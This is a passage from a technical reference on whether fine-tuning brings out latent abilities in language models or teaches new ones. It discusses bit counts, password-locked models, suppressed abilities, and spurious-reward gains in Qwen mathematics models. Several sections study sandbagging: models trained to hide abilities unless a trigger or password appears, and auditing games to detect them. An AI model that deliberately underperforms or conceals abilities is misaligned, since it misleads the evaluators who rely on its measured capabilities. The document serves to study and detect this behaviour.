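Another way to limit information is to restrict how many parameters fine-tuning can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, while recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. The relationship fit a logistic curve, with recovery rising slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off.

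These counts are upper bounds on the minimum, because a better choice of parameters or training settings might need fewer. The study says only that its approach offers "a potential route" to distinguishing elicitation from teaching.

A model with such a small update must rely mostly on its frozen weights, but those contain general skills as well as knowledge of particular tasks. The shift-and-reverse cipher from the start of this reference is one of 50 (25 possible shifts, each with or without reversal), so specifying it takes only $\log_2 50\approx5.6$ bits. A model that can already reverse words and shift letters could store that choice in a single number, even if it had never seen the two steps together.

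Results from other methods suggest that the number of parameters needed also depends on model size and training method. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* describes updates of less than 1 kilobyte (about 8,000 bits) that often came close to full fine-tuning. This worked only for large models trained by reinforcement learning.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation* adapts models by setting fewer than 0.05% of their weights to zero and changing nothing else. This matched full fine-tuning in the largest models tested. Under GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the gap from full fine-tuning shrank steadily as models grew from 0.5B to 8B parameters. Larger models may need smaller updates because they have more latent abilities, because they are easier to adapt in general, or both.

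A small percentage of weights can also carry a lot of information. In an 8B model, 0.05% is 4 million weights, and the choice of which ones to delete can encode tens of millions of bits. The NeurIPS study avoids this problem by choosing its parameters at random, so their positions contain no information about the task.

The learning rate matters too. In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, Xu and Zhang matched LoRA by training a random subset of a model's weights, but with a larger learning rate than they had expected. An evaluator who used the usual rate might have concluded that the task needed more trainable parameters than it did.

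### Fast learners and low EDL

Model A's 3 bits are calculated only from its losses, so they would be the same whether the loss fell after one example because the model already had the ability or because it learned a new rule from that example. Comparing models A and B in bits therefore has the same ambiguity as comparing their example counts.

Suppose a model assigns equal probability to all 50 ciphers and can apply each of them. A single coded word may be enough to identify the right one, and identifying it takes about 5.6 bits on average. Many cases of elicitation involve just as little information. The model initially had no information favoring this cipher and would learn any of the other 49 with equally few bits, although one could call the result elicitation of reversing and shifting.

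The starting model and the training algorithm together determine which rules take few bits to learn. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a related result about prequential regret, the extra code length needed because the learner did not start with its final predictions. Regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, measured relative to the weights that the same algorithm tends to produce. Weights that the algorithm reaches easily therefore have short descriptions. A model that can easily adapt to many unfamiliar rules may have a low EDL on all of them.

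The same objection applies to the pattern of EDL per example. If a novel task has only one concept, the model learns it from the first example and gains nothing from the rest. EDL per example then falls from the start, as it does in elicitation, even though the model has learned something new.

A fast learner can also pass the peak before the evaluator's first measurement. With 100 separate concepts, the peak comes at about 179 examples. If the concepts come in groups of ten and a good learner can infer a whole group from one member, that learner's peak comes at about 18 examples. An evaluator whose smallest training set has 32 examples would see only the decline.

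The experiments Donoway and colleagues list do not rule this out. Pre-teaching shows that prior knowledge can lower EDL, but not that a low EDL always comes from prior knowledge. The shuffled labels cannot reveal a difference in learning speed, because no model can generalize from them. The consistent results across model sizes are some evidence against the most extreme version of the objection, that every large model would show the elicitation pattern on every task. The missing experiment is to fine-tune small and large models on the same fixed random rules and compare their EDL at equal final loss.

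Donoway and colleagues advise holding the training algorithm fixed across models in such an experiment, because EDL depends on it. But the learning rate has to suit each model's size, so it is better to tune it for each model and keep only the batch size and the number of examples the same. Reporting the EDL at several learning rates would show how much the comparison depends on this setting.

### When the bits are enough

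The number of bits alone can sometimes establish prior knowledge. Suppose a model learns to match 1,000 French words to 1,000 English ones. If the pairing were arbitrary, specifying it would take $\log_2(1000!)\approx8{,}500$ bits. If Alice sent only 200 bits during fine-tuning and the final model matches every word correctly, the other 8,300 or so bits must have come from the starting model or the questions, and general learning speed cannot account for them.

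Real vocabulary is less arbitrary than this because many French and English words resemble each other, so the true figure is lower. The argument still works for tasks that consist mostly of arbitrary facts, but it is much weaker for programming or mathematics, where nobody knows how many bits the ability requires.

For those tasks, an evaluator can use EDL in place of example counts in the four-cell design, which compares both models on both tasks. One practical advantage is that the evaluator can subtract the novel task's information floor when it is known. The floor is 525 bits for perfectly learning a random order over 100 tokens. If the target model absorbs 600 bits and the control 1,500, the control absorbs 13 times as much above the floor (975 bits versus 75). The evaluator can rarely do this for the target task, because its floor is usually unknown.

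## Testing the controls on models with known hidden abilities

When a control suggests that a commercial model had a latent ability, nobody can check whether it did. But researchers can build models whose abilities they know and measure how often a fast gain leads to the right conclusion. In a false positive, the model lacked the ability but learned it so quickly that the evaluator calls it latent. In a false negative, the model had the ability but improved so slowly that the evaluator concludes it learned the task from the fine-tuning data.

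The false-positive rate is $P(\text{fast}\mid\text{absent})$, and the false-negative rate is $1-P(\text{fast}\mid\text{latent})$. Estimating both requires models known to have the ability and models known to lack it. The published experiments include few models known to lack it, so false negatives are much better understood than false positives.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues made a password-locked model by fine-tuning a capable model on good answers to prompts that contained a password and on a much weaker model's answers to prompts that did not. For programming, they used a 7B DeepSeek model and took the weak answers from a 1B Pythia model. The locked model's score with the password shows that it still has the ability and how much performance could be recovered. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked model on correct solutions to other problems, with no password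 in the prompts.

On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than 4. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer is more informative than a multiple-choice answer and harder to memorize. A choice among four options carries at most 2 bits, so 300 MMLU answers carry at most 600 bits, far too few to teach 57 subjects. The cutoff for "fast" therefore has to suit the task, since an evaluator who required fewer than 100 examples would have recorded a false negative on MMLU.

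"One demonstration" also understates the amount of training. The researchers tried 256, 512 and 1,024 passes over the single example and kept whichever gave the best test score. This selection gives a small advantage compared with gains this large, but researchers should choose the number of passes for a control model the same way.

Poor demonstrations were a more serious source of false negatives. When the task was to explain the mistake in a piece of code, the locked model stayed well below its score with the password after fine-tuning on reference explanations, but came very close to it after fine-tuning on explanations from the strong model it had learned to imitate. Llama 7B's often incorrect demonstrations raised the locked models above Llama 7B's own level but often left them far below their full ability, no matter how many they were trained on.

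### Training on weak answers

As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned the locked models on answers from the weak model that these models already imitated when the password was absent. This should not have helped, but correctness rose slightly on two of the four tasks.

This result suggests another control, which is to train a model on weak answers. If the model becomes clearly better than those answers, it probably had some of the ability already, because weak answers can hardly teach a strong ability. An evaluator could try this on any model and wouldn't need good demonstrations.

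Training on weak answers is not a dependable test yet. The effect was small, and it was strongest when training ran for four times as many epochs as it did with good demonstrations. It may also be a side effect of how the researchers made the locks, since on MMLU it mostly went away when they built the lock with correct answers instead of another model's probabilities. A clear gain from weak answers would still be informative, but the lack of a gain would mean little.

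### Locking from scratch

Fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially, so a lock added after pretraining may be unusually easy to undo. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models of 18 million parameters on a toy task with 32 simple functions, each of which turns four digits into four others. Each item gives the model two functions and a starting input. The model must write the result of the first function and then apply the second function to it. For example, function 3 turns 1 6 1 8 into 0 9 0 7, and function 5 turns that into 0 0 7 9.

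The weak version of the task replaces 16 of the functions with ones that return their input unchanged. A locked model therefore uses all 32 functions when given the password and only 16 otherwise.

Some models first learned all the functions and were then locked by fine-tuning. Others were trained on the locked data from the start, so they had never used the hidden functions without the password. The second group needed 2 to 4 times as much data to recover to the same extent, though still only a small number of demonstrations. Weak answers produced gains only in the models locked by fine-tuning, a result the researchers call preliminary.

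A factor of 2 to 4 can change what an evaluator concludes from the controls. If an ability takes four times as many examples to bring out, the four-cell contrast is a quarter as large. A contrast of 10 would fall to 2.5, and the evaluator might attribute a contrast that small to a poorly matched novel task.

The experiment doesn't include a model trained only on the weak version, so we don't know how many demonstrations it takes to learn the 16 functions from scratch. If it takes only slightly more than the locked models needed, their fast recovery is weak evidence that they had a hidden ability.

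### Suppressed and never-taught models

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) trained a model to have an ability, fine-tuned it until the ability seemed to be gone, and then fine-tuned it again to bring the ability back. Their paper, *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, also included models that had never been taught the ability.

In one experiment, a model of about 3 million parameters learned to count several letters in a string. The researchers fine-tuned it to count only the letter b, and then retrained it to count a. It usually recovered this ability within 100 to 1,000 training steps. A control model that had learned to count b but never a needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a, and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates.

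The advantage was therefore between 4.5-fold and 45-fold in these cases. It shrank to 1.5-fold when b had been very rare in pretraining, because the suppressed model then needed about 3,000 steps. Even the fastest recovery, at 100 steps, used a lot of data (9,600 strings, if the batches were the same size as in the rest of the fine-tuning).

Their second experiment comes closer to ordinary language. They pretrained models of 91 million parameters on simple children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, and then retrained them on stories with twists. The control was a filtered twin, pretrained on the same collection without the twist stories. A classifier then estimated how many of each model's stories had a twist:

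| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Six suppressed models (range) | 12–69% | 44–88% | 50–81% | 75–94% |
| Suppressed model starting at 12%, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Suppressed model starting at 12%, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never-taught control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The two suppressed models that started level with the control make the fairest comparison. Both were ahead of it after 30 and 300 steps, but by 3,000 steps the difference had disappeared, as expected if prior knowledge mainly affects how fast a model learns.

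The percentages are probably very noisy, though. All but one are multiples of 1/16, rounded to the nearest percent, which suggests that each comes from about 16 stories. If so, the gap between 56% and 31% is nine stories versus five, which could easily be due to chance. The models' loss on twist stories is better evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the suppressed models, and the control's loss never got as low.

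Jain and colleagues did not fine-tune a smaller model or use a novel task. The filtered twin makes size an unlikely explanation for the fast gains, but the twin might also have learned other new story features more slowly. They could have checked this by teaching both models a feature that neither had seen.

### When the model's status is uncertain

A model that once had an ability may have lost it. Jain and colleagues also worked with transformers whose weights they had compiled directly from a short program, so they knew exactly what ability each model started with. After they fine-tuned at a large learning rate, they could not revive that ability. If a test had used such a model as an example of latent ability, its slow recovery would have been wrongly counted as a false negative, since the ability was probably gone. With a password-locked model, the evaluator can avoid this problem by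 using the password just before the test to check that the ability is still there.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a similar rule. It classes knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or other trigger can recover it without changing the weights, and as erased otherwise. The paper acknowledges that a model can relearn some erased knowledge through light fine-tuning. Such cases are poor tests of the controls because it is unclear whether the model kept a trace of the knowledge or learned it again.

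*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) shows how the choice of data can cause errors in either direction. The paper edited models to stop them from reproducing a memorized secret, then trained them on the secret itself. The edited models reproduced it again within 1 to 3 steps. The unedited model took 2, so one of the edited models was faster. The paper concludes that the edit had not removed the secret, which fits its finding that a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity) could still detect it perfectly.

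But the training data contained the answer, and the table of step counts has no row for a model that had never seen the secret. Such a model might also memorize a short string in a few steps. The researchers could easily create a novel task by teaching the same model a new random string of equal length.

They did use a randomly initialized control in a second test, with background text that never mentioned the secret. The unedited model reached a probability above 0.9999 for the secret after one step, while the edited model stayed below 0.003 for all 50 steps and the random control below 0.016. This was a false negative, because the edited model looked as if it had never known the secret even though the probe could still detect it. By contrast, when O'Brien and colleagues ran a similar test with Wikipedia text, their suppressed model recovered and the filtered twins did not.

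### Errors in an auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could identify models with hidden abilities. One team prepared five models, two of which performed worse unless a trigger was present. A second team had to find those two without knowing how the first had trained them. The AI Security Institute, which ran the game with two other organizations, says the auditors hoped fine-tuning would improve the models with hidden abilities more than the others.

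The auditors fine-tuned each model for many epochs on one successful demonstration of a task. This training, together with runs after the game, recovered the full performance of both models with hidden abilities, so there were no false negatives. But the size of the gain was a poor measure of how much had been hidden. One model gained about 35 percentage points on a set of computer-security puzzles from fine-tuning, but only 13 from its trigger.

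Some models without hidden abilities also improved. One gained 10 points on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, and an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B model that the auditors used for reference gained 10 points on part of BBH. Most of the models rose to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe after seeing one game. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could succeed by repeating the moves from that one game.

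The tic-tac-toe gains are clear false positives for latent ability, but the two 10-point gains may not be. Taylor and colleagues were looking for deliberate underperformance, and by that standard any gain in an honest model is misleading. But an honest model can still have an ability that ordinary prompts fail to bring out. To measure false positives for latent ability, researchers therefore need models that lack the ability.

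The auditors also hoped to detect hidden abilities by checking whether gains on one task spread to others. Greenblatt and colleagues had seen similar transfer when training on one area of mathematics unlocked the others. In the game, transfer was misleading in both directions. A single programming demonstration raised the reference model's BBH score by 10 points, as much as a BBH demonstration did. The model that underperformed only on security puzzles showed almost no transfer to them from other tasks.

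The relevance of the training data matters for the same reason. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues also tested elicitation on password-locked models, and they recovered hidden performance by training models not to refuse requests. None of the models improved when Taylor and colleagues tried this, and they point out that earlier studies often used data much closer to the evaluation. If an evaluator's data is far from the target task, a lack of improvement is weak evidence that the ability is absent.

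The auditors classified two of the five models correctly, but this doesn't measure the error rate of fine-tuning, because they ran out of time to train every model on every task. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate error rates. Detecting two out of two models gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 16% to 100% for the detection rate. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 5%, researchers would need to test at least 59 independent never-taught models and get no false positives.

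### The missing comparison

None of these experiments fine-tunes locked, never-taught and smaller models on the same examples and also includes a novel task. Researchers could start with the 32-function task, which would take little compute, and train large and small models from scratch in two versions. The locked version would learn all 32 functions but use 16 of them only with the password. The never-taught version would see the same number of items, but those 16 functions would return their input unchanged with or without the password.

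The novel task would use 16 new functions, drawn at random after this training. Their names should also have appeared in training as functions that return their input unchanged, so that every model starts both the target task and the novel task with the same wrong habit. The researchers would fine-tune a fresh copy of each model on each task and count the examples it needs to reach criterion.

The four-cell contrast divides the target model's advantage over its control on the target task by its advantage on the novel task. These are the results it should give if it works:

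| Target model | Control model | Expected contrast | Meaning of a different result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, locked | Large, never-taught | Well above 1 | False negative |
| Large, locked | Small, never-taught | Well above 1 | False negative |
| Large, never-taught | Small, never-taught | About 1 | False positive |
| Large, locked | Small, locked | About 1 | Size changes how easily a latent ability comes out |

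The third row matters most because it tests whether the method can distinguish a fast learner from a model with a latent ability. In the last row, the contrast is close to 1 because both models have the ability, not because the target model lacks it.

The researchers should fix the cutoff before they see the results, then repeat the whole experiment with different functions and newly trained models. At 18 million parameters, training 60 or more models of each kind should be affordable. The results might not carry over to models with billions of parameters, so the researchers would still need to run a smaller version of the experiment at that scale, using filtered twins.

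### Artificial and natural hidden abilities

Even a method that passed this test might miss natural latent abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a password-locked model can follow a simple rule that depends on the prompt, while a model may fail naturally for much more complicated reasons. They also trained their models specifically to do the task well when given the password. This may have made good answers more salient, or easier for fine-tuning to reach, than in a model that picked up the ability in passing. They expect their results to be less informative about ordinary failures of prompting than about deliberate underperformance.

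Taylor and colleagues similarly warn that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. Such models might be easier to detect if they reason openly about what they are doing, or harder if they resist the training.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning brings out natural hidden abilities more slowly than password-locked ones. In Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's experiment, latent knowledge of a medical code gave the model only about a fourfold advantage, and the model still had to train on each code. Facts and skills may differ, but a false-negative rate measured on password-locked models probably underestimates the rate for natural abilities. Researchers should include some natural cases in the test, such as facts that a model gives correctly in a small share of sampled answers, and report the error rate for those cases separately.

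## Both controls applied to mathematics gains in Qwen models

In 2025, two groups of researchers tried to explain why Qwen2.5 mathematics models improved so much from very little useful training signal. Both compared Qwen with models from other families, and one also generated a novel task. Their explanations differed, and experiments from 2026 suggest that each was partly right.

### Rewards that contain no answers

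The training method was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses problems whose final answers a program can check and doesn't require worked solutions. In GRPO, the algorithm both groups used, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. Training then makes the answers that scored above the average for that problem more likely and the others less likely.

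Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, but replaced the usual reward with increasingly useless ones. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems. These are the gains after 300 steps:

| Reward | Answers that earn it | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---:|
| Ground truth | Correct answers | 29.1 |
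| Majority vote | Answers that match the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Answers that match a wrong label | 24.1 |
| Random | Any answer, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer that puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

Training on a single problem with a correct label, a method from earlier work, gave a gain of 26.0 points.

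The random reward matters most here, because it removes the main rival to latent ability. A model that learns quickly might pick up a lot from 29 worked solutions, but it cannot learn which answers are right from a coin toss. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, state this formally:

$$I(R_t;C_t\mid H_t,X_t)=0$$

Given the problem $X_t$ and the training history $H_t$, the reward $R_t$ carries no information about whether the answer is correct ($C_t$). The gain must therefore come from something the model already had, from the problems themselves, or from a side effect of the algorithm. What the model already had could be a reasoning skill, memorized answers, or merely an unhelpful tendency that training happened to remove.

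### The same training in other families

Shao and colleagues gave the same training to eight more models, including six from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. Random and incorrect rewards almost never helped these six and sometimes made them worse. Only ground-truth rewards clearly improved the OLMo models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models gained from every reward except, in some cases, the random one.

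Model size also seemed to matter. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed more than 100 steps to benefit from random rewards, while the 7B model improved within 50. The researchers conjecture that larger models retain more knowledge from pretraining, which random rewards can bring out.

The comparison between families suggests that Qwen's gain depended on its pretraining. It doesn't show that mathematics data made the difference, since public models from different families differ in many other ways, and these models started from very different scores (9.0% for OLMo2-7B). Instruction tuning is another possible cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of the experiment, comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an instruction-tuned Llama. The Llama gained little, but so did the instruction-tuned version of the Qwen model. Instruction tuning is still a poor explanation of the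 whole difference, given Shao and colleagues' results for Llama and OLMo models without it.

### Writing Python without running it

Shao and colleagues propose that the training amplified a habit Qwen already had. On 65.0% of MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its solution, although it had no way to run the code and had to predict the output itself. It got 60.9% of these problems right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.)

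With most rewards, the share of answers containing Python rose to about 90% within 15 steps. With random rewards, it rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%. Averaged over the rewards, 58.3% of the model's improvement came from problems on which it switched from ordinary language to code.

The best evidence that code helped comes from an experiment without training. The researchers made each model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. If the two experiments are comparable, this opening gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B about 70% of the gain it got from random rewards.

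The habit also explains some results in other models. OLMo2-7B-SFT, an instruction-tuned OLMo model, wrote Python 98.0% of the time and did worse with it than without it. Rewarding format or incorrect answers lowered its score. When the researchers gave those rewards only to answers without Python, the model gained 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively. So this control model could improve with equally uninformative training, but the original rewards didn't stop it from writing Python.

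But code can't explain all of the gains. With the same ban on Python, format rewards stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but incorrect rewards helped it as much as before on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues present code as a case study and mention less repetitive answers as another behavior that training may bring out.

They also had to explain how a random reward could favor any habit, since GRPO on average rewards and penalizes every answer equally. They point to clipping, a rule that limits how far a token's probability can move in one round of updates. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can move up to 0.6 or down to 0.4. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so only the lower limit applies.

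In Shao and colleagues' derivation, random rewards on average push a token's probability back once it has crossed a clipping limit. A very likely token can cross only the lower limit, so the net push is upward, and the model does more of what it already tended to do. When they removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a robust gain over 650 steps, although individual runs sometimes improved or worsened by chance.

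### A low starting score

Some of the gain may reflect how the researchers measured the starting point. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard text placed around a user's message, considerably lowered the Qwen models' scores before the training. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training was a return to the score it had without the template.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found similar problems in most of the seven popular reinforcement learning papers they reviewed, including "Spurious Rewards". These papers reported starting scores well below those in Qwen's own releases or in standardized tests. In quite a few cases, the original model, when properly evaluated, did better than the trained model.

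In a post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues report that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. This gain required no training and was nearly as large as the gain from random rewards. Their paper describes one such prompt, made of meaningless placeholder text.

Placeholder text can't supply any mathematics, so by Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, the model already had much of the ability to answer these problems. Most of the gain from random rewards looks like elicitation. It is still unclear whether the model worked out the answers or remembered them.

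### Problems the model had seen before

Wu and colleagues tested whether models had memorized MATH-500 by giving them only the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing part exactly for 54.6% of the problems, and its continuation contained the right answer to the full problem for 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. In one example, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B received only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" and wrote the rest of the problem and solved it.

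Predictable wording could explain a few exact matches, so the researchers repeated the test on problems published after the model's release. On LiveMathBench from May 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems and answered 2.0% correctly from the partial text, about the same as Llama. On AIME, it completed 20% of the 2024 problems and none from 2025. These results are very good evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data, often with solutions.

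The AIME results in "Spurious Rewards" are also consistent with memorization. On the 2024 problems, random and incorrect rewards each raised the score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for ground-truth rewards. On the 2025 problems, which were written after the knowledge cutoff of every model in the study, rewards other than ground truth changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. There are 30 problems, so 4.5 points is little more than one extra correct answer.

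A model that has memorized a problem may still be able to do more than recite its answer. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar benchmark problems, but stopped using code when they retold the problems with a different story. They think this suggests that pretraining included many solutions in Python. The model may have memorized methods tied to familiar wording, in which case both explanations are partly true.

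### Retesting on RandomCalculation

To avoid memorized problems, Wu and colleagues generated RandomCalculation, a set of arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. Each expression uses the four basic operations to combine whole numbers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. In separate experiments with 5-step and 10-step problems, they trained models on 700 problems and tested them on another 300.

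The answers often have many decimal places, so a model would almost never earn a reward for an exact match. The researchers used a graded reward instead:

$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the correct one, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer 1% away from a large correct value gets a reward of about 0.495. The correct answer in one published example is 8586.00036544592. A model that skipped the middle of the expression and just added $45^2$ and $81^2$ would answer 8586 and get a reward above 0.999, so a high reward does not always mean that the model did the whole calculation.

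With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on both sets. Random and incorrect rewards gave at most small, unstable gains on 5-step problems, and these faded on 10-step problems. The researchers attribute the 5-step gains to learning the format. An inverted reward, which favored wrong answers, quickly ruined performance. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also needed correct rewards to improve, and fell below its starting level with the other rewards.

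These results form a rough version of the four-cell contrast. With random rewards, Qwen gained far more than Llama on MATH-500, but neither gained reliably on RandomCalculation. Qwen's advantage must therefore come from something specific to MATH-500 and similar problems, rather than mathematics in general. The contrast has no meaningful numerical value, because MATH-500 results are the share of correct answers and RandomCalculation results are a graded reward.

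Wu and colleagues also conclude that the results rule out Qwen's stronger mathematical ability as the cause. That conclusion is too strong, because RandomCalculation removes the words, the geometry and the need to choose a method along with the memorized problems. A habit of setting up word problems in Python might help a lot on MATH-500 but hardly at all on a long expression that is already set up. New word problems in the style of MATH-500 would be a better-matched novel task.

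They also compared the wording of answers before and after training, and it overlapped much more on MATH-500 than on RandomCalculation. With random rewards, the overlap on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.601 for MATH-500 and 0.251 for 10-step RandomCalculation problems. They interpreted this as a sign of retrieval, but a model that already assigned high probability to its method would also change its answers less.

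### Random rewards on newly generated problems

The main challenge to the memorization account came in September 2026. Mao and colleagues tested random rewards on checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, using newly generated arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K. Unlike the comparison of Qwen with Llama, this design keeps the architecture and number of parameters fixed. These are the average gains after 500 training steps:

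| Checkpoint | Gain with correct rewards | Gain with random rewards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early pretraining (34 billion tokens) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining (3.9 trillion tokens) | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | — | 26.8 |

Mid-training is a later stage with a curated mix of high-quality and task-focused text. The model at that checkpoint could not have memorized the new problems, yet random rewards raised its average score from 13.5% to about 40%. Memorized answers therefore can't explain every gain from random rewards.

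However, the effect varied widely between runs and checkpoints. Four of the eight runs at that checkpoint ended between 59.0% and 77.5% and produced most of the average gain. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points. Testing one checkpoint with one seed could therefore have shown a large gain or a loss.

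In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, the model's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no evaluation exceeded 23%. Random tokens can't teach arithmetic, so the successful run must have made an existing ability easier to use. Picking the best run uses the correct answers, but choosing one run out of 32 provides only 5 bits of information, far too few to teach a model arithmetic.

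This supports Shao and colleagues' general idea that uninformative training can amplify a useful habit, but it does not establish that using Python was the habit that mattered in Qwen, or that clipping caused the amplification. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that clipping made models more confident, but greater confidence alone was not enough to improve their scores. They propose that random rewards do less damage to accurate models because these models produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

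Mao and colleagues tested that proposal by training two checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint still gained more on average. It gained 13.7 points with one set of answers and 4.5 with the other, while the earlier checkpoint gained 2.9 and 0.6. The difference must therefore come partly from the model being trained.

### Observations that separate the two explanations

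The two explanations make different predictions about some of these results:

| Observation | Amplified reasoning habits | Memorized problems |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards help Qwen on MATH-500 | Expected | Expected |
| Qwen can complete MATH-500 problems from partial text | No prediction | Expected |
| Random rewards help much less on AIME 2025 | Surprising, unless the problems are too hard | Expected |
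| Asking for Python helps without training | Expected | Expected only if the memorized solutions use Python |
| Qwen stays accurate when the numbers change | Expected | Surprising if it memorized only answers |
| Random rewards do not reliably help on RandomCalculation | Expected only if the habits do not suit long arithmetic | Expected |
| Random rewards help some OLMo checkpoints on new problems | Expected | Surprising |

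Memorization probably explains a good part of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, and habits probably explain some of the rest. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, still calls the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. In a 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues write that gains from random rewards can be large without reflecting "genuine capability improvements". They also recommend routinely using random and other uninformative rewards as controls.

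Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed about 273 of the 500 exactly. Researchers could narrow the question further by comparing the gain from random rewards on those problems with the gain on the other 227. If the gain occurs almost entirely on the 273, memory is the better explanation, but if it is about as large on the rest, habits are. They would have to compare problems of similar difficulty, since famous problems may also be easier.

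### New skills and accessible support

Correct rewards worked better than random ones on every new task, so they may have taught the models something. On RandomCalculation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B ended with a higher average reward than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model, but Llama did not. Wu and colleagues conclude that Qwen learned to apply its accurate single-step arithmetic to longer problems.

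The gains in OLMo are even larger. At the end of pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the new arithmetic problems, and after 500 steps of training with correct rewards, it solved about 82%. The early checkpoint barely improved with the same training, so the later one must already have had related skills or a partly formed version of the ability. An intermediate checkpoint, at 462 billion tokens, reached up to 97.5% on questions about invented facts but only 8.5% on the arithmetic. How quickly a model learns one new task therefore poorly predicts how quickly it will learn another.

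Li and Liu's account of elicitation and creation offers a way to classify such gains. They call the set of behaviors a model can practically produce its accessible support. Their argument starts from a formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$q^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model's probability of answer $y$ to problem $x$, $R$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 1% and a wrong one 99%. If the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, and $\beta$ is 0.2, training multiplies the right answer's odds by $e^5$, or about 148, and its probability rises to 60%. The score improves greatly, although the original model could already produce the answer.

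The formula does not explain the random-reward results. When rewards are random, every answer has the same expected reward, so the best policy under the formula is the unchanged model. Clipping and chance differences between runs belong to the optimization process, which Li and Liu deliberately leave to other kinds of analysis.

They describe accessible support as a diagnostic concept with no single way to measure it. The nearest thing to a test is repeatedly sampling the original model, with the prompt, sampling settings and number of attempts fixed beforehand.

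On RandomCalculation, the number of attempts allowed can change the conclusion about what training did. Suppose a model gets each of 10 steps right 70% of the time. It solves 2.8% of the problems in one attempt, 37% in 16 attempts and 94% in 100. If training raises its accuracy per step to 95%, it solves 60% in one attempt. That is more than the original model solves in 16 attempts, which suggests that training created an ability, but less than it solves in 100, which suggests that training only made an existing ability more reliable.

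If the original model succeeds under a stated budget, that is good evidence that the behavior was within reach, as long as a lucky guess is unlikely. Failure mostly shows that the budget was too small or the behavior is rare. Even success would not have settled the dispute over Qwen, because an answer is within the model's accessible support whether the model remembered it or reasoned its way to it.
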